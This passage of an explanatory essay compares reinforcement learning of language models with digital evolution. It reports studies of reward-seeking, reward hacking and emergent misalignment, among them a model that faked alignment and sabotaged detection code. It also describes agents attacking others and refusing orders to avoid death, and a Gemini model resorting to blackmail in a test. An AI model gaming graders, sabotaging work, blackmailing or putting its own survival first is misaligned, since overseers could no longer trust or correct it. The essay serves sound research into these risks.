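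The same researchers also tracked 15 features of a second model's internal activity while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and neutral ones ended near where they began. Most of the change came in the first three to five of 20 updates. The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation is true by definition, the close match confirms that the researchers estimated its terms well. The equation does not predict which traits will spread, since calculating *ω* requires the updated model.

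Predicting how training will change a model requires some idea of what the model already does and what the reward favours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction *π* of attempts, and scores *Ā* above the average on a standardized scale, gains log-weight *κη* × *π* × *Ā* per batch, where *κη* is a constant of the training method. If two behaviours have the same advantage *Ā*, one that appears in half of all attempts gains 50 times as much log-weight per batch as one that appears in 1% of them. In the report, this combination of prevalence and advantage predicted changes better than a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning did.

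Random mutation produced the variations in Avida and in Sims's simulator, whereas reinforcement learning selects from attempts that reflect a language model's existing habits, which come largely from text. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the outcome as "rich-get-richer dynamics". In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the switch was very rare in the text they had learned from, reinforcement learning cut the small probability they gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

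Gradient descent can also make a behaviour more likely in a situation where the model never tried it. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under a particular rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model uses the same weights in different situations, so success in one can change its behaviour in another. Selection among separate organisms, as in Avida, cannot do this because a trait can spread only if some organism already has it.

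### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

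A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose developers can run only 12 rounds of training, and each round on one kind of task doubles the weight of any strategy that succeeds there. Each kind of task has its own trick, which starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. Training on one kind of task strengthens reward-seeking on every kind, but the only trick it strengthens is the one for that task.

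| Kinds of task | Rounds for each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 409,600 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 6 | 6,400 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 1 | 200 | 4,096 |

With one kind of task, the trick stays 100 times as common as reward-seeking, but with 12 kinds, reward-seeking ends up about 20 times as common as any trick. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with another toy model, in which reward-seeking dominates if the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

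In Chalmers's experiment, an early parallel from digital evolution, the learning rules worked on new tasks only if they had evolved on a variety of tasks.

However, the calculation leaves out an important competitor to reward-seeking, honestly doing what the user asked, which is also a general strategy and also benefits from variety. If graders rewarded exactly what developers intended, the two strategies would earn the same reward and variety would favour neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage on tasks where the grader makes mistakes that a model can anticipate.

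One can also describe such selection without assuming that the model contains a goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that a cognitive pattern will spread to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, weighted by how likely the pattern was beforehand. The paper uses "motivation" only as a summary of how inputs lead to outputs, so the motivations it describes are apparent goals.

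### What o3 did when its beliefs changed

The study of OpenAI's o3 is the most direct test so far of whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task instead of honesty, its odds of breaking a promise were multiplied by about 68. The same belief multiplied the early version's odds by only about 2.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents they invented, the grader favoured one style, while users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law favoured another. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly used the grader's style. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions simply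 became more responsive to any documents they had learned from.

The method needed documents that described conflicting authorities, because an earlier design with only one authority gave misleading results. In that design, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. With conflicting authorities, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

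These findings have several limits. Reward-seeking may depend on context, so a model might seek the grader's approval when programming but not in conversation. Some models also recognized the conflict as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that, which would make reward-seeking look like obedience. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not apply to the product people used.

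*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Longer or more varied training of o3 may explain the different results, but no controlled comparison has tested this. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

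It is also unclear what kind of goal o3 acquired, if any. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, by a researcher who studied o3, rejects the common view that it simply wanted reward in each episode, and says "we can't tell what it is".

Evidence from inside another model comes closer to testing for an internal evaluator. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model could also use such a representation as information about what counts as a correct answer, without valuing the grader's approval. Ackley and Littman's agents did not raise this problem, because their evaluation network was used only for evaluation.

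### When cheating in training spreads

Reward hacking is the usual name for an exploit that a model learns during reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested for it with four games that each had a loophole, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a chance to grade its own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

Such a model might also behave badly elsewhere, which would be more serious. Sims's falling towers could not, because all they did was fall. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of behaviours, so changing one can affect others. In the first well-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate insecure code, without using any reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and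 asserted that humans should be enslaved.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning later that year. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with code for research on detecting such behaviour, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

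Højmark and colleagues' results suggest the same. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average without extra training, and by 86 points after training to exploit tests.

Reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to cheat without making it egregiously misaligned. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with two families of open models and programming-contest problems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models consistently learned to cheat, but that wider misalignment appeared less consistently.

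One of Anthropic's remedies, "inoculation prompting", is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats and still receives the reward, but it misbehaves less elsewhere, so the reward alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour. That misbehaviour seems to depend on what the model learned to associate with cheating from the many texts about people who cheat. An Avida organism that halted during a test had no such associations, and no message from Ofria could have changed the effects of its halting.

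### Language models that avoid death

The question of where a goal comes from also arises when researchers put language models into artificial-life worlds. In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world with food to gather. The agents used up energy, died when they ran out, and could share, attack or reproduce. Nobody told them to survive. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%.

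Selection in the simulated world cannot explain this behaviour, though it looks like the drive that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's agents. An agent's death did not change the language model's weights, so deaths could not make later agents more cautious the way they do in an evolving population. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on text, which is full of people and characters who try not to die.

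*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a simulated body contained a controller with at most a few dozen adjustable numbers, far too simple to have learned anything from text. The controller's internal clock ran 20 times more slowly near food. When the clock ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. The controllers never received a reward, but Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival still acted as a fitness criterion.

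In one version of this world, a weak built-in force already guided the body roughly towards the food. The controllers that evolved there pushed constantly backward, which kept the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors, although a hand-built controller that used them did better. In another version, the guidance was out of date, and the controllers evolved to use their sensors. The share of time they spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. Selection in that world produced everything they did to stay near food, and they didn't need an inner wish to survive.

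A language model can also acquire a goal from another model. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating a "teacher" model's answers, and that sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*). Replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts from training did not. They conclude that the behaviour came largely from the teacher, although they could not identify which examples passed it on.

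Experiments could separate these sources. If agents avoid death in the first generation, before any selection, the tendency came with the model. Researchers could also replace words such as "energy" and "death" with neutral labels, keeping the rules the same but removing their resemblance to familiar stories. Where agents pass on altered instructions or weights, researchers could adapt one of Shkolnikov's controls, which kept mutation but made a controller's lifetime independent of food. If language-model agents became more cautious over the generations only when caution affected survival, selection in the simulation would be the likely cause.
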